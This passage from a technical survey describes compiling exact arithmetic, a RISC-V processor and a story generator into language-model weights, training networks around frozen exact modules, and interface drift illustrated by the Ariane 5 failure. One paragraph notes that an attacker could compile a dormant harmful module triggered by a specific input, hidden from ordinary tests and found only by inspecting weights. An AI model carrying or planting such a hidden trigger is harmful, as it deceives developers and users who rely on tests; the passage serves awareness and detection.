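Tzamos writes that the transformer's execution is correct whenever the compiled program is. This argument is based on how the weights were built, not on a machine-checked proof. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) adds some independent evidence from a separate rebuild of the idea, which matched a reference interpreter on every test program.

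The scoring formula also requires precise arithmetic, because the right entry's score is always exactly 1 above the next highest, however large the scores are. At address 4,097 the scores are nearly 17 million, and 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent every whole number that large. The entries for 4,096 and 4,097 can then tie, and the head would return the average of two unrelated values.

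No learned layers can overrule Percepta's interpreter, because the network contains nothing else. For the same reason it cannot hold a conversation.

### Four obstacles inside a pretrained model

Putting a module into an existing language model is harder, because the designer has to accept that model's architecture. Earlier attempts used training to join the two. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) adds an arithmetic module to two small open models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. When the text reaches an expression such as "4262 * 59 =", the module supplies the digits of the answer, and then the host model continues the text. The module adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers of up to six digits, but the two factors in a multiplication can have at most seven digits in total. It should not intervene on any other input.

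The hand-compiled adder would fail in these models for four reasons.

The program's numbers would arrive at the wrong scale, because both models divide the vector by its root mean square before each attention or feed-forward step to keep the numbers in a manageable range. A slot that holds 12 might reach the next step as 6 or as 0.1, and the factor varies more than 250-fold. The feed-forward layers also have no built-in constants, so they cannot subtract 9 directly.

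Sah's answer is to keep the number 1 in a reference slot. Normalization multiplies the reference and the data by the same unknown factor, so their ratio is still correct. The module then has to divide one by the other using only the neurons these models have. It relies on the identity

(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr) · (−eᵘv) du = v/r,

where r is the reference, v is the value, u runs over all real numbers, and SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is a function the models already use. Multiplying r and v by the same factor slides the curve sideways without changing the area under it. The module replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen neurons, each responding at a scale about 1.7 times the one before. This spacing adds a relative error of less than seven in a million, provided the scales cover the whole range of the unknown factor.

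Sah also proves that no single layer of this kind can make a reliable yes-or-no decision at every scale. As the unknown factor shrinks, the layer's output shrinks at least as fast as the square of that factor. Deciding whether z is at least 10, for example, therefore takes two layers.

The adder also relied on slots that mark each token's position, which these models lack. Granite encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. With ordinary positive weights on the rotations, a token at the right distance scores 1, but tokens at the wrong distance still score at least 0.61, and their values get mixed into the copy. Sah gives some rotations negative weights, which keeps the right distance at 1 and lowers all other distances up to 1,024 tokens to −0.355 or less. If there is nothing to fetch, attention goes to tokens with empty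 values and the module reads zero.

In Qwen, 24 of the 32 layers use Gated DeltaNet instead of ordinary attention. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a memory that it updates at every token. It also has a short filter that covers the current token and the three before it. Sah clears the module's part of the memory at each step and uses only the filter. Chaining several layers extends the reach to as many as nine tokens back.

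Granite and Qwen both use vectors of 2,560 numbers, and language processing uses all the available directions. Sah proves that clearing any of these directions loses information. The module's variables therefore go in new slots added to the vectors, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The weights between old and new slots are zero, so the language layers never read the module's slots directly.

The two halves still share one normalization factor, an average over the whole vector. Adding K nearly empty slots to d existing ones lowers that average, so Sah multiplies the old slots' weights by √(d/(d + K)), which is 0.83 for Granite. The language values still shrink slightly whenever the module's slots hold data. If the squared length of that data is 1% of the language slots' squared length, they shrink by about half a percent at most.

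Shared embeddings cause the last problem. Qwen uses one table both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token. If a new slot marks the input token "7", the same entry also raises the score for outputting "7". Sah stores each mark twice and has the output stage read one copy with a gain of +255 and the other with −255. Their effects on the score cancel unless the module writes to one of the copies.

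This recipe does not work unchanged in every model. On Google's Gemma 4 E4B, Sah tested only a small logic circuit. It worked in the first 19 of the 42 layers and failed in the later ones, which share some of their attention data.

### How accurate the module is

Sah tested both models on 1,200 new problems with whole numbers of one to six digits, and on 50 sentences with a sum in the middle. The figures are for the 16-bit number format that such models usually use.

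| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, unmodified model | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| Correct digits from the module itself | 99.2% | 100% |
| Correct answers, model with module | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Sums inside a sentence, unmodified model | 26% | 42% |
| Sums inside a sentence, model with module | 98% | 100% |

For comparison, Sah fine-tuned each model on 12,800 worked examples with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuned Granite got 42.2% of problems right and Qwen got 61.7%. Neither could do a sum mid-sentence and then continue fluently.

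The trained Qwen is a weak baseline. Sah reports that it scored 61.7%, while the unmodified model scored 73.7%, so the training apparently made Qwen worse. Longer or better-designed training might have done much more. A stronger comparison is the usual practice of sending the sum to a Python program, which scored 100% and needs no new weights. Sah argues for using the module where operators forbid the model to run outside code, or where pausing to call a program would delay other requests.

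### Who controls the answer

The gap between the module's own digits and the final answers comes largely from the host model. While the module is active, it adds a large bonus to the correct token's score, at least 66 in the failures that Sah analysed. A token's probability is proportional to e^score, so a bonus of that size multiplies the correct token's odds by more than 10²⁸, and the host's own scores no longer matter. The host's layers also cannot change the module's calculation, because they have no connections into its slots.

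Once the answer is complete, the bonus falls to zero and the host's own predictions determine what comes next, so it may write extra digits. For −4 × 224865, the module produced −899460, and Qwen then appended another 0. Granite turned 5227, the correct result of 5284 − 57, into 522784. All seven of Qwen's errors were of this kind. They occurred mostly in bare equations, where the surrounding text doesn't indicate that the number has ended. Sah could have forced a space after each answer but chose not to, because the next character might be a full stop.

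The module controls a number's digits but not where the number ends or what the host does with it afterwards. In a set of word problems, an early version of the module gave Granite correct results in a token format it rarely encounters. In many cases, Granite misread the result or treated it as possibly wrong.

### What happens to the host's other abilities

Sah fixed a test plan in advance and compared the models before and after on 4,392 questions in mathematics, science, logic and medicine. Granite's score rose from 56.5% to 56.9% and Qwen's from 66.1% to 66.4%. Both models passed a statistical test designed to rule out a loss of more than 0.75 percentage points.

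The modified models sometimes write different text from the originals, though the quality is about the same. On 80 open-ended prompts, Qwen wrote the same 48 tokens as before in 77.5% of cases and Granite in 50%. Rounding and the shared normalization factor slightly change the scores, and one changed token can change the rest of the text.

Sah points out that the same property could help an attacker, who could compile a harmful module that stays inactive until a particular input arrives. Ordinary tests of the model's abilities would not reveal it. Finding it would require inspecting the weights for unusual structure or checking them against the developer's originals.

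Sah's ablations, which remove one part of the construction at a time, show what each part does. These figures come from a different set of sums, which were easier for the unmodified models. The science questions are multiple choice, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Version | Sums, Granite | Sums, Qwen | Science, Granite | Science, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.7% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 93.0% |
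| Full construction | 96.7% | 99.7% | 76.7% | 92.7% |
| Longer vectors but no program | 24.7% | 73.3% | 77.7% | 92.7% |
| One neuron scale instead of many | 8.3% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 91.5% |
| Ordinary position weights (Granite), memory left on (Qwen) | 15.0% | 51.1% | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| No correction for longer vectors | 92.2% | 50.0% | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| Old and new slots mixed together | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.7% | 25.0% |

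With only one neuron scale, both models did worse at sums than with no module. A faulty module with this much influence over the output replaces the host model's correct answers with wrong ones.

Sah also tried clearing existing slots in Granite instead of adding new ones. The module still got 97.5% of the sums right, but Granite lost most of its ability to write. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14 to 1,743.

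With ordinary storage, the longer vectors increase Granite from 3.7 to 7.2 billion weights and Qwen from 4.2 to 10.2 billion. Almost all the added weights are zeros, so Sah also wrote a version that stores only the nonzero ones, 1.3 million for Granite and 2.4 million for Qwen. This version still takes about 36% longer than the original Granite to process a 2,048-token text, and 49% longer than the original Qwen.

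### What Sah proved and what Sah tested

Sah's theorems, proved by hand, cover the module's building blocks: the division method, copying between tokens, and the limit on how much the module can disturb the language slots. One result covers multiplication, where the module adds products of digits and calculates the carry. For totals up to 81, the error in 32-bit arithmetic is always below 0.15, and only an error of at least 0.5 could change a carry. The guarantee does not extend to the usual 16-bit format, in which Granite made a few carrying errors. Scripts check the constants and test examples, but Sah notes that they are not a machine-checked proof.

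The finished module also has to recognize a sum, find where each number begins and ends, and choose the right output tokens. The evidence that these parts work together comes from tests. There are about four trillion ways to add two signed six-digit numbers, and Sah's main test contained 1,200 problems of all kinds. The module in Qwen got every one right, so with 95% confidence it fails on fewer than 0.25% of similar problems, an error rate that is good for a language model but too high for a calculator.

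### A whole processor in the weights

*Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) builds a general-purpose processor, rather than a single function, into Qwen 3.5 4B. The processor follows the open RISC-V design and can run programs written in C or MicroPython. A compiler calculated the weights of 11 layers, which come before Qwen's own 32.

Sah switches off Gated DeltaNet's running memory, but Agrawal uses it as the processor's RAM. The memory normally blends each new entry into what it already holds. Agrawal configures the layer so that stored entries don't decay and writes happen at full strength, and gives every address its own row. Each write then replaces exactly one row and leaves the others unchanged.

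The processor passes the official RISC-V test suite, according to OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026). *Qwenputerの中身をほどく* (technews, 2026) reports no mismatches with a reference machine across about 230,000 output positions. These tests are much more thorough than most in this field, but they don't prove that the processor will run every program correctly.

Qwen writes a request for a calculation in the format it learned for calling outside tools, and the processor layers write the reply into the text. PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026) reports that the combination scored between 97.5% and 100% on sets of 40 arithmetic problems, about the same as ordinary Qwen with a Python tool. It also explains that the system needs a separate driver program to load the processor's basic software into memory and hide the processor's intermediate tokens from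 Qwen's layers. Anyone relying on the processor therefore has to trust the driver as well as the weights.

Qwen controls more of the process here than in Sah's design, because it determines whether to call the processor, writes the request, and reads the reply as ordinary text. According to technews, it tends to recheck exact results, sometimes until it runs out of tokens. An earlier version of the system did worse than Qwen alone on some long chains of operations.

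### Running one language model inside another

QwenPU adds a unit to Agrawal's processor that handles many numbers at once. The extended processor can run stories260K, a language model with 260,000 weights that writes children's stories. But it runs the model one instruction at a time, and the host has to process a token for each step. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that each character of the story takes about 25,000 host tokens.

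LM² also puts a story generator inside a host network, but compiles it directly into layers, so the host needs only one token per character. This compilation required designing the generator around the host's 16-bit number format, which represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly but rounds 257 to 256.

Each hidden neuron in the generator adds up whole numbers and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, using the two-relu formula from the hand-compiled adder. The formula is exact if the highest and lowest possible totals differ by at most 511, because one of its two equivalent forms then stays within 256. In the first layer, 24 inputs each contribute between −7 and 7, so the totals span at most 336. In the next two layers, each neuron has at most 500 inputs that count for +1 or −1. Chawla and Dhiman trained the generator under these limits, which guarantee without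 testing that every threshold decision is exact for every possible input.

The researchers tested the complete system against a separate whole-number version of the generator. The two versions produced the same text in runs of 300 characters, both alone and after a conversation. The researchers note that this does not verify every possible sequence.

The restrictions make the stories worse. Bits per character measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

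| | QwenPU, 4B host | LM², 0.8B host | LM², 4B host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host tokens per character | about 25,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the model file | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB | about 56 GB |
| Bits per character | 0.894 | 1.145 | 1.132 |

On average, stories260K gives the correct next character a probability of about 54%. The LM² generator in the 0.8B host gives it about 45%, even though the generator has about 20 times as many weights as stories260K. The comparison slightly favours QwenPU, because Chawla and Dhiman measured stories260K with its original 32-bit weights, while QwenPU runs it with 4-bit ones. The token counts don't translate directly into speed, because the hosts and the added layers differ in size. With the host's own layers skipped, LM² writes 85 to 90 characters per second on one graphics processor. An earlier build that ran every layer wrote about 7 per second.

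The host is much larger than either job requires. The 0.8B model's vectors grew from 1,024 numbers to 5,632 to make room for the generator. Chawla and Dhiman do not claim this design is better than running a small story model as a separate program, which would be easier to update and might need less memory.

Exactness here means that the compiled generator faithfully copies the trained one. Unlike multiplication, story generation has no correct answer, and the characters in the generator's stories become inconsistent within a few sentences.

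While a story is under way, the host cannot change any of its characters, because a flag in the compiled layers makes the host's own layers add nothing to the story's tokens. But the host's output determines when a story begins. A routing program prompts the host to classify whether a message calls for a story and compares its scores for "yes" and "no". In a test with 60 messages, the 0.8B host sent all 30 story requests to the generator, along with four other messages, including a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

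## Can a network learn to use a fixed exact module?

Sah inserted an exact module without any training, and so had to work out in advance how the module would find its inputs. A network can instead learn what to send to the module, but its training then depends on errors that appear only after the module has run.

### What freezing protects

Call the learned network f, its weights θ and the exact module M. The combined system H(x) = M(f(x)) turns an input x into an intermediate value z = f(x) and applies M to it. M is frozen, which means that training never changes its weights. To improve f, the training program needs to know how the output changes with θ, and the chain rule gives

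∂H/∂θ = ∂M/∂z · ∂f/∂θ.

The first factor is M's slope at the value f has just sent. The second is how that value depends on f's weights.

Suppose f estimates a car's speed v from a camera image, and M computes the stopping distance v²/10, for brakes that slow the car at 5 metres per second squared. The training data pair each image with a measured stopping distance but don't include the speed. For one image the measured distance is 40 metres, so the speed was 20 metres per second. If f outputs 10, M returns 10 metres. With the squared error as the loss, the gradient with respect to v is 2 × (10 − 40) × (10/5) = −120, so training raises the estimate towards 20.

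If f's estimate starts at −10 instead, M again returns 10 metres, but the gradient is +120, so training pushes the estimate down to −20. M also returns 40 metres for −20, so the loss is zero and training stops. If the estimate is exactly 0, M's slope is zero, so f gets no correction even though M's answer is off by 40 metres.

Freezing M guarantees that it still computes v²/10 after training, but does not restrict v. Given an unfamiliar image, f may output a very wrong speed, and M will return the exact stopping distance for that speed.

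### The Neural Compiler

In *The Neural Compiler*, Sheneman (2026) builds hybrids of this kind for physics. The compiler turns a formula written in the syntax of Scheme, a small programming language, into a frozen module for PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The source language has 51 operations, including arithmetic, sines, loops and matrix algebra.

Sheneman's guarantees hold on a program's safe domain. This is the set of inputs for which no step divides by zero, takes the square root of a negative number or takes the logarithm of a number that isn't positive. Two theorems describe the module there:

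- Correctness: for every input in the safe domain, the module returns what the source program would return in PyTorch's floating-point arithmetic.
- Gradients: if the program is differentiable and the input is in the interior of the safe domain, the module's gradient is the program's true derivative. The theorem excludes points where a conditional switches branches, kinks in functions such as the absolute value, and singular points of matrix operations.

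The proofs are short because the module carries out the program's own operations in order, using PyTorch's version of each. They therefore assume that PyTorch implements those operations correctly. They also assume that the input is safe, but nothing in the design keeps the output of a learned f inside the safe domain. Another theorem states that if training finds the true mapping from x to z, which is the hard part, the hybrid is correct on every safe input, including inputs unlike the training data.

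Sheneman also bounds the error of a chain of modules. Suppose someone replaces each module with a learned approximation whose error is at most εᵢ, and module j can magnify a change in its input by at most Lⱼ. The error of a chain of k modules is then at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ ⋯ Lₖ.

In a chain that squares a number, adds 1 and cubes the result, inputs between −2 and 2 give the cubing stage values up to 5, where its slope is 75. If each learned stage is off by up to 0.01, the bound on the final error is about 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.01 = 1.51. With compiled modules every εᵢ is zero, so the bound is zero too.

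In Sheneman's test of this chain, the learned version had a mean squared error of about 1,400, which rose to 5.9 billion on inputs four times as large. The compiled version had no error. The comparison puts the learned stages at a disadvantage, because each was trained only on numbers between −2 and 2.

Exact modules still magnify errors from f. Near an input of 2, this chain multiplies a small error by 300, so if f is off by 0.01, the answer is off by about 3. Gradients grow and shrink in the same way. Five squarings in a row compute x³², whose slope is about 69 billion at x = 2 and 0.000000015 at x = 0.5. Sheneman addresses this by adding each module's input to its output, and with this change every training run on deep chains converged. But a chain that passes z + z² instead of z² to the next stage no longer computes the original program, even if every module is exact.

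### Exact gradients that lead to the wrong answer

Sheneman tested the compiler on 15 physics equations, leaving one to three constants in each to be learned from data with 2% noise. Training recovered the constants of 13 equations to within 1%. Versions that Sheneman wrote by hand in PyTorch gave identical results, so the accuracy came from knowing the form of the equation. The compiler's advantage is that nobody has to write each module by hand.

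The two failures had correct modules and exact gradients. One was the oscillator, A sin(ωt + φ), whose constants came out more than 95% wrong. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022), in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent*, explain why frequency is hard to learn this way. As the guessed frequency ω varies, the error rises and falls many times, and gradient descent stops at the bottom of whichever dip it starts in. Even with the right amplitude and phase, training on a ten-second recording finds the true frequency only if the first guess is within about 0.07 cycles per second of it. For a hundred-second recording, the guess has to be ten times closer. Sheneman's fitted oscillator had a mean squared error of 0.50, the same as a model that always outputs zero would have on a wave of amplitude 1, so training may simply have shrunk the oscillator's amplitude toward zero.

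Hayes and colleagues avoid the ripples by training with a different function, a wave that can fade over time. The optimizer can let the wave fade, shift its frequency and then bring it back to full strength. For single waves, this was nearly as accurate as methods that don't use gradients.

The other failure was the Lorentz factor from relativity, 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where training had to find c and missed by 19.8%. Sheneman attributes this to flat gradients caused by the singularity where v reaches c. When v is a tenth of c, raising c by 20% changes the result only from 1.0050 to 1.0035, far less than the noise. When v is close to c, the slope is very steep, and a slightly smaller c puts the input outside the safe domain. Because the safe domain depends on the constant being learned, a training step can exclude an input that the theorem previously covered.

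A learned part can also take over some of the module's function. Sheneman modelled a damped pendulum as a compiled gravity term plus a small network meant to learn the friction. The gravity constant settled at 5.16 instead of 9.81, and the network compensated for the error. This hybrid still predicted the motion better than an ordinary network did, so testing only its predictions would not have revealed the wrong constant. When Sheneman compiled the whole equation and trained only its two constants, the gravity constant came within 0.08% of the correct value.

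### When the module is discrete

The carry in the hand-compiled adder is 0 for sums up to 9 and 1 from 10 upwards. If f sends 8 when it should send 12, changing the 8 to 8.01 doesn't change the carry. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019) notes that the gradient of a discrete solver exists almost everywhere but is zero. A zero gradient affects training in a similar way to action aliasing in safety filters. Robustness also leads to zero gradients, because the version of the carry that tolerates errors of up to a quarter is flat everywhere except between 9.25 and 9.75.

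Ordinary programs with branches have the same problem. In *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026), Sheneman gives the example "if x < α, return βx, otherwise return γx". Gradient descent can learn β and γ but never α, because α only determines which branch runs.

A small example shows how the main workarounds differ. Suppose f outputs a probability p and sends the module a bit b, which is 1 with probability p. The resulting loss is (b − 0.4)², which is 0.16 when b is 0 and 0.36 when b is 1. The average loss is 0.16 + 0.20p. Its gradient with respect to p is always 0.20, so the best p is 0.

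A smooth relaxation sends p itself in place of the bit. Training then minimizes (p − 0.4)² and reaches a loss of zero at p = 0.4. In use, the system has to send a real bit, and rounding 0.4 to 0 raises the loss to 0.16. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) calls this change the discretization gap and separates it from the gaps caused by imperfect training and by the relaxation itself. Many relaxations have a temperature setting that controls how close the smooth values are to discrete ones. According to *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), lowering the temperature reduces the bias in the gradient but makes the gradient noisier.

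Some discrete programs have a continuous version that gives exactly the same results on definite inputs. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) represents true as the vector (1, 0) and false as (0, 1), and proves that every program in its small language compiles correctly to a matrix. An input of (0.5, 0.5) gives an even mixture of the results for true and false, so gradients can pass through the compiled program. The language is restrictive because a program must generally use each variable exactly once. Networks linked to these compiled programs learned faster and from less data.

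A straight-through estimate uses the real bit to compute the answer, but computes the gradient as if the bit were p. In the example, the average estimate is 2(p − 0.4), which is zero at p = 0.4. Training stops there with an average loss of 0.24, although 0.16 was possible. When p is below 0.4, the average estimate has the wrong sign. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) explains that the bias is small when the computation after the discrete step is nearly linear. In practice the method often works. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) used a similar shortcut, treating a whole solver as a negative identity function in the gradient calculation, and performed as well as more complicated methods.

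Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the module. It tries a bit, measures the loss and adjusts that bit's probability accordingly. At p = 0.2, the estimates average to the true gradient, 0.20, but one trial in five gives 1.8 and the other four give −0.2, which has the wrong sign. The problem grows with the number of possible inputs. A network that has to send a calculator two three-digit numbers has about a million pairs to choose from, and almost every random try fails.

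Supervised calls avoid the problem by training f on the correct inputs for the module. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, put a calculator inside Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They labelled each training example with the right operation and numbers, and trained the part that feeds the calculator on those labels. Another part learned from the ordinary training signal how to use the result. The model correctly answered 99% of the problems in a standard arithmetic test. With an added module of the same size but no calculator, it correctly answered 70% of all the problems and 22% of the multiplications. The method needs labels, which are easy to generate for plain arithmetic and harder for word problems.

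Dietz and Klakow also tried adding a trainable path around the calculator, which lowered the final accuracy. They suspect that the extra path learned faster than the path through the calculator but generalized badly. A host model can also end up not using a module at all. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) reports on a small Qwen model trained with fixed arithmetic layers. On word problems with numbers of ordinary length, the model answered 55.0% correctly with the layers on and 55.5% with them off.

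### Compiled libraries inside a language model

In *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether a language model could learn to use compiled algorithms when trained only on final answers, with no labelled calls. They attached a small differentiable computer to the last layer of Llama 3.2. The model's output selects a program from a library and supplies its inputs. Both are probabilities, so during training the computer runs every program at once and weights the results. Training updated all the language model's weights but left the compiled programs unchanged.

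This worked for arithmetic. The version with 1 billion weights learned to use a calculator perfectly for numbers below 128 within nine passes through the training data. A tiny model trained from scratch also reached 100%, after 132 passes. The calculator was a lookup table of every possible answer. In a separate test, a simple network learned to use such a table much more easily than a circuit built from logic gates. But tables grow quickly, and one operation on numbers below 1,024 needs over a billion entries, so Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest training with a table and then replacing it with a circuit or an ordinary calculator that takes the same inputs. The swap is safe if the model has learned to send definite numbers, since an ordinary calculator can't accept a mixture of 7 and 9.

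The model did much worse at sorting. With a correct insertion sort in the library, it correctly sorted 37% of eight-letter strings and 33% of twelve-letter ones. Saldyt and Kambhampati blame the difficulty of learning to extract single letters from tokens that may contain several, when the only supervision is the final answer. Insertion sort also often takes hundreds of steps, over which the differentiable computer accumulates numerical errors. If each step left 99% of the probability on the right state, 300 steps would leave about 5%. But length alone didn't prevent learning in a simpler test. A small network learned to use a 48-step recursive program perfectly, but scored only 46% with one version of a 32-step program.

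### What training finds instead

A network may be able to represent an exact algorithm that training never finds. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) set the weights of BERT, an early language model, by hand so that it solved a class of simple logic puzzles perfectly. They then trained the same network on several hundred thousand puzzles. It solved new puzzles from the same generator almost perfectly, but its accuracy was 57% on the hardest puzzles from a different generator, where guessing would give about 50%. The trained network had learned to use statistical hints, such as that a statement is more likely to be provable when the puzzle contains more rules.

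Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) followed up their library experiment with *Mind The Gap*, a study of this gap in graph neural networks, which pass information between the connected points of a graph. They compiled two algorithms into such networks: breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths. They also trained networks on these algorithms and on depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up. The table gives the trained networks' accuracy on graphs larger than those they were trained on.

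| Trained on | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| Breadth-first search, one neighbour at a time | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 92.2% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| Depth-first search, simpler training records | 11.7% | 20.8% |

Saldyt and Kambhampati conclude that networks learn algorithms that do many things in parallel much more easily than algorithms that must go one step at a time. The variants in the table are evidence against the explanations that depth-first search is hard to learn because its training records are longer or because they are more complicated. Depth-first search also reached about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training, so the failure was in generalizing to other sizes. These results cover only three algorithms in one kind of network.

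Even the accurate networks had not learned the intended algorithm. Their attention patterns resembled it slightly in the first few steps and then diverged. About 500 weights are enough to express breadth-first search or Bellman-Ford exactly. But when Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks of that size from 1,024 random starting points, the best results were 99.6% for breadth-first search and 88.8% for Bellman-Ford.

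### Freezing the module or training it

These results suggest starting from the compiled weights and letting training adjust them, which might help M fit the layers around it or correct a program that was only approximately right. But the loss depends only on the combined output of f and M, so training can change M to compensate for an error in f. In the stopping-distance example, suppose M computes kv² with k = 0.1, and f outputs a speed of 10 when the true speed is 20. If k is trainable, raising it to 0.4 gives the right distance of 40 metres and reduces the loss to zero, but the speed is still wrong and M now describes a car with brakes a quarter as strong.

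When Saldyt and Kambhampati trained their two compiled networks further, average accuracy fell to about 81% for one and 82% for the other. The results depended heavily on the order of the training examples. One network's best run still scored 100% in testing, but this doesn't prove that its new weights are correct. The original argument for correctness was that a compiler had derived the weights from the program, and that argument no longer applies once training changes them. Someone would have to prove the property again for the new weights.

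Sheneman's physics modules are a compromise in which the operations are fixed but training can change chosen constants. After training, M still computes a formula of the specified form, but the guarantee doesn't cover the constants' values, as the pendulum example showed.

The later Sheneman system extends this to whole programs. It freezes a compiled interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and passes gradients through it to the constants in the program it is running. A language model proposes the programs, so gradient descent doesn't have to make discrete choices, which it handles badly. Sheneman reports that, on measurements of how batteries lose capacity, this search beat hand-written formulas at extrapolating from early data and matched them when it had more data. The interpreter's correctness theorem covers how a proposed program runs, but not whether the program describes a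 battery well.

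## Does the module still receive the inputs its proof assumed?

A proof about a module covers only the inputs that its assumptions describe, and those assumptions can stop holding without anyone touching the module. Interface drift is a change in what reaches a component, or in what its inputs mean, that has this effect. Take the module that computes a stopping distance of v²/10 metres from a speed v in metres per second, and suppose its proof covers speeds from 0 to 60. The drift could take three forms:

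- The value leaves the proved range. Someone installs the module in a faster vehicle, which sends it 75.
- The encoding changes. A new speedometer reports kilometres per hour, so a car doing 10 metres per second sends 36, and the module returns 130 metres instead of 10.
- The meaning changes. The network that supplies the speed starts to report the speed of the car in front. The number is in range and in the right units, but it describes the wrong car.

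A single comparison catches the 75. The other two numbers are ordinary speeds, so finding the fault takes information from outside the module.

### Ariane 5 and the number that did not fit

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement.

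One routine in that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It calculated the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in the flight, so the value exceeded that limit and the conversion raised an error.

Engineers had looked for errors of this type and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four but left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, arguing that physics limited these values or that the margin was large. The Board found no evidence that anyone had tested this argument against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code did not record the reasoning either,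 so an outside reviewer would have struggled to find that it depended on an assumption about the flight path. The Board thought that suppliers of critical equipment should have to declare such limits on its use.

The rocket did not need the routine's results after lift-off, but the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. On those rockets, this allowed a countdown to restart quickly after a short hold, which happened once, in 1989.

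The out-of-range value caused damage because of how the system responded to the overflow. The specification required the processor to shut down after any error, on the assumption that errors come from broken hardware and a backup can take over. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down one 72-millisecond cycle earlier for the same reason. The main unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the flight computer read as flight data. Because of this encoding error, the computer swivelled the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

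A range check therefore needs a safe response as well as a correct limit. If the software had capped the value at 32,767 and carried on, the flight would probably have continued, since nothing in flight needed the result. The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. The European Space Agency decided to switch off the alignment routine after lift-off and to keep the processor running when it detects a fault (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996).

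A realistic test would have exposed the problem. The project simulated many complete flights, but used software stand-ins for the two inertial units because managers had decided in 1992 to leave out the real ones. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this decision but saw "a definite risk" in relying on the unit's separate tests or its record on Ariane 4. ESA's corrective measures included simulating real trajectories on the unit's own electronics. A software stand-in had also hidden the docking robot's fault.

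An overflow can also occur without raising an error. Dietz and Klakow limit the calculator in their language model to ten digits, which is all their benchmark needs, and note that numbers too long for a 64-bit integer would have to be processed in several smaller steps. 64-bit integer arithmetic usually wraps around when a result is too large. The square of 5 billion is 2.5 × 10¹⁹, but a 64-bit multiplication that wraps around returns about 6.6 × 10¹⁸, which looks plausible.

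### Which inputs does the module accept?

The arithmetic module that Sah built into two language models has to find its inputs in running text. Its guards, some of which are range checks, keep it silent unless the text contains a calculation it can handle. In Sah's tests, the module stayed silent on all 500 prompts with numbers of seven to ten digits and on all 400 multiplications that were too long for it.

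Other guards detect text that the module should not act on. The final version did not trigger on any of 10,400 unsuitable prompts, which included news articles, program code, dates, decimals and chains of several operations. With 95% confidence, it would trigger on fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar prompts. Without the guards, it triggered on 27% of 1,100 unsuitable prompts in Granite and 36% in Qwen. Removing the guards also reduced accuracy on valid sums from 100% to 67% in Granite and 36% in Qwen.

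The low figure applies only to the kinds of prompt Sah thought to include. An earlier version for Granite triggered on all 50 prompts in which only the first number had a dollar sign. Sah fixed this with a stricter guard, so the module now ignores amounts of money, including the many in word problems that it could have worked out.

The module also misses sums it should handle. When the prompt was only a sum such as "999+1=", Granite gave the right answer in 23 of 32 cases, while Qwen got all 32. The first token of a text can have an unusually large vector in Granite, and normalization then shrinks the signal that records how many digits the number has. The signal falls below a threshold, so the module does not respond. In one such case, putting any separator before the sum fixed the problem. Neither model's module responds to "888+-25=", because the tokenizer, the program that splits text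 into tokens, merges the plus and minus signs into one token that the module does not recognize.

Sah calls this silence clean, and it is better than writing wrong digits with overwhelming confidence. But the host model then answers without the module. For "99939-3=", Granite wrote "3=3=3=3=". Most failures of this kind would be harder to spot, because the text doesn't show whether a number came from the module or from the host's guess.

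### Right digits in the wrong tokens

Granite's tokenizer joins up to three digits into one token, so long numbers seldom reach Granite as strings of single digits. An early version of Sah's module wrote its answers one digit per token. Sah tested it on the first 60 questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Granite alone answered 41 correctly (68.33%). With the module, it answered 22 correctly (36.67%), missing 19 questions it had answered correctly alone and correcting none of its earlier errors.

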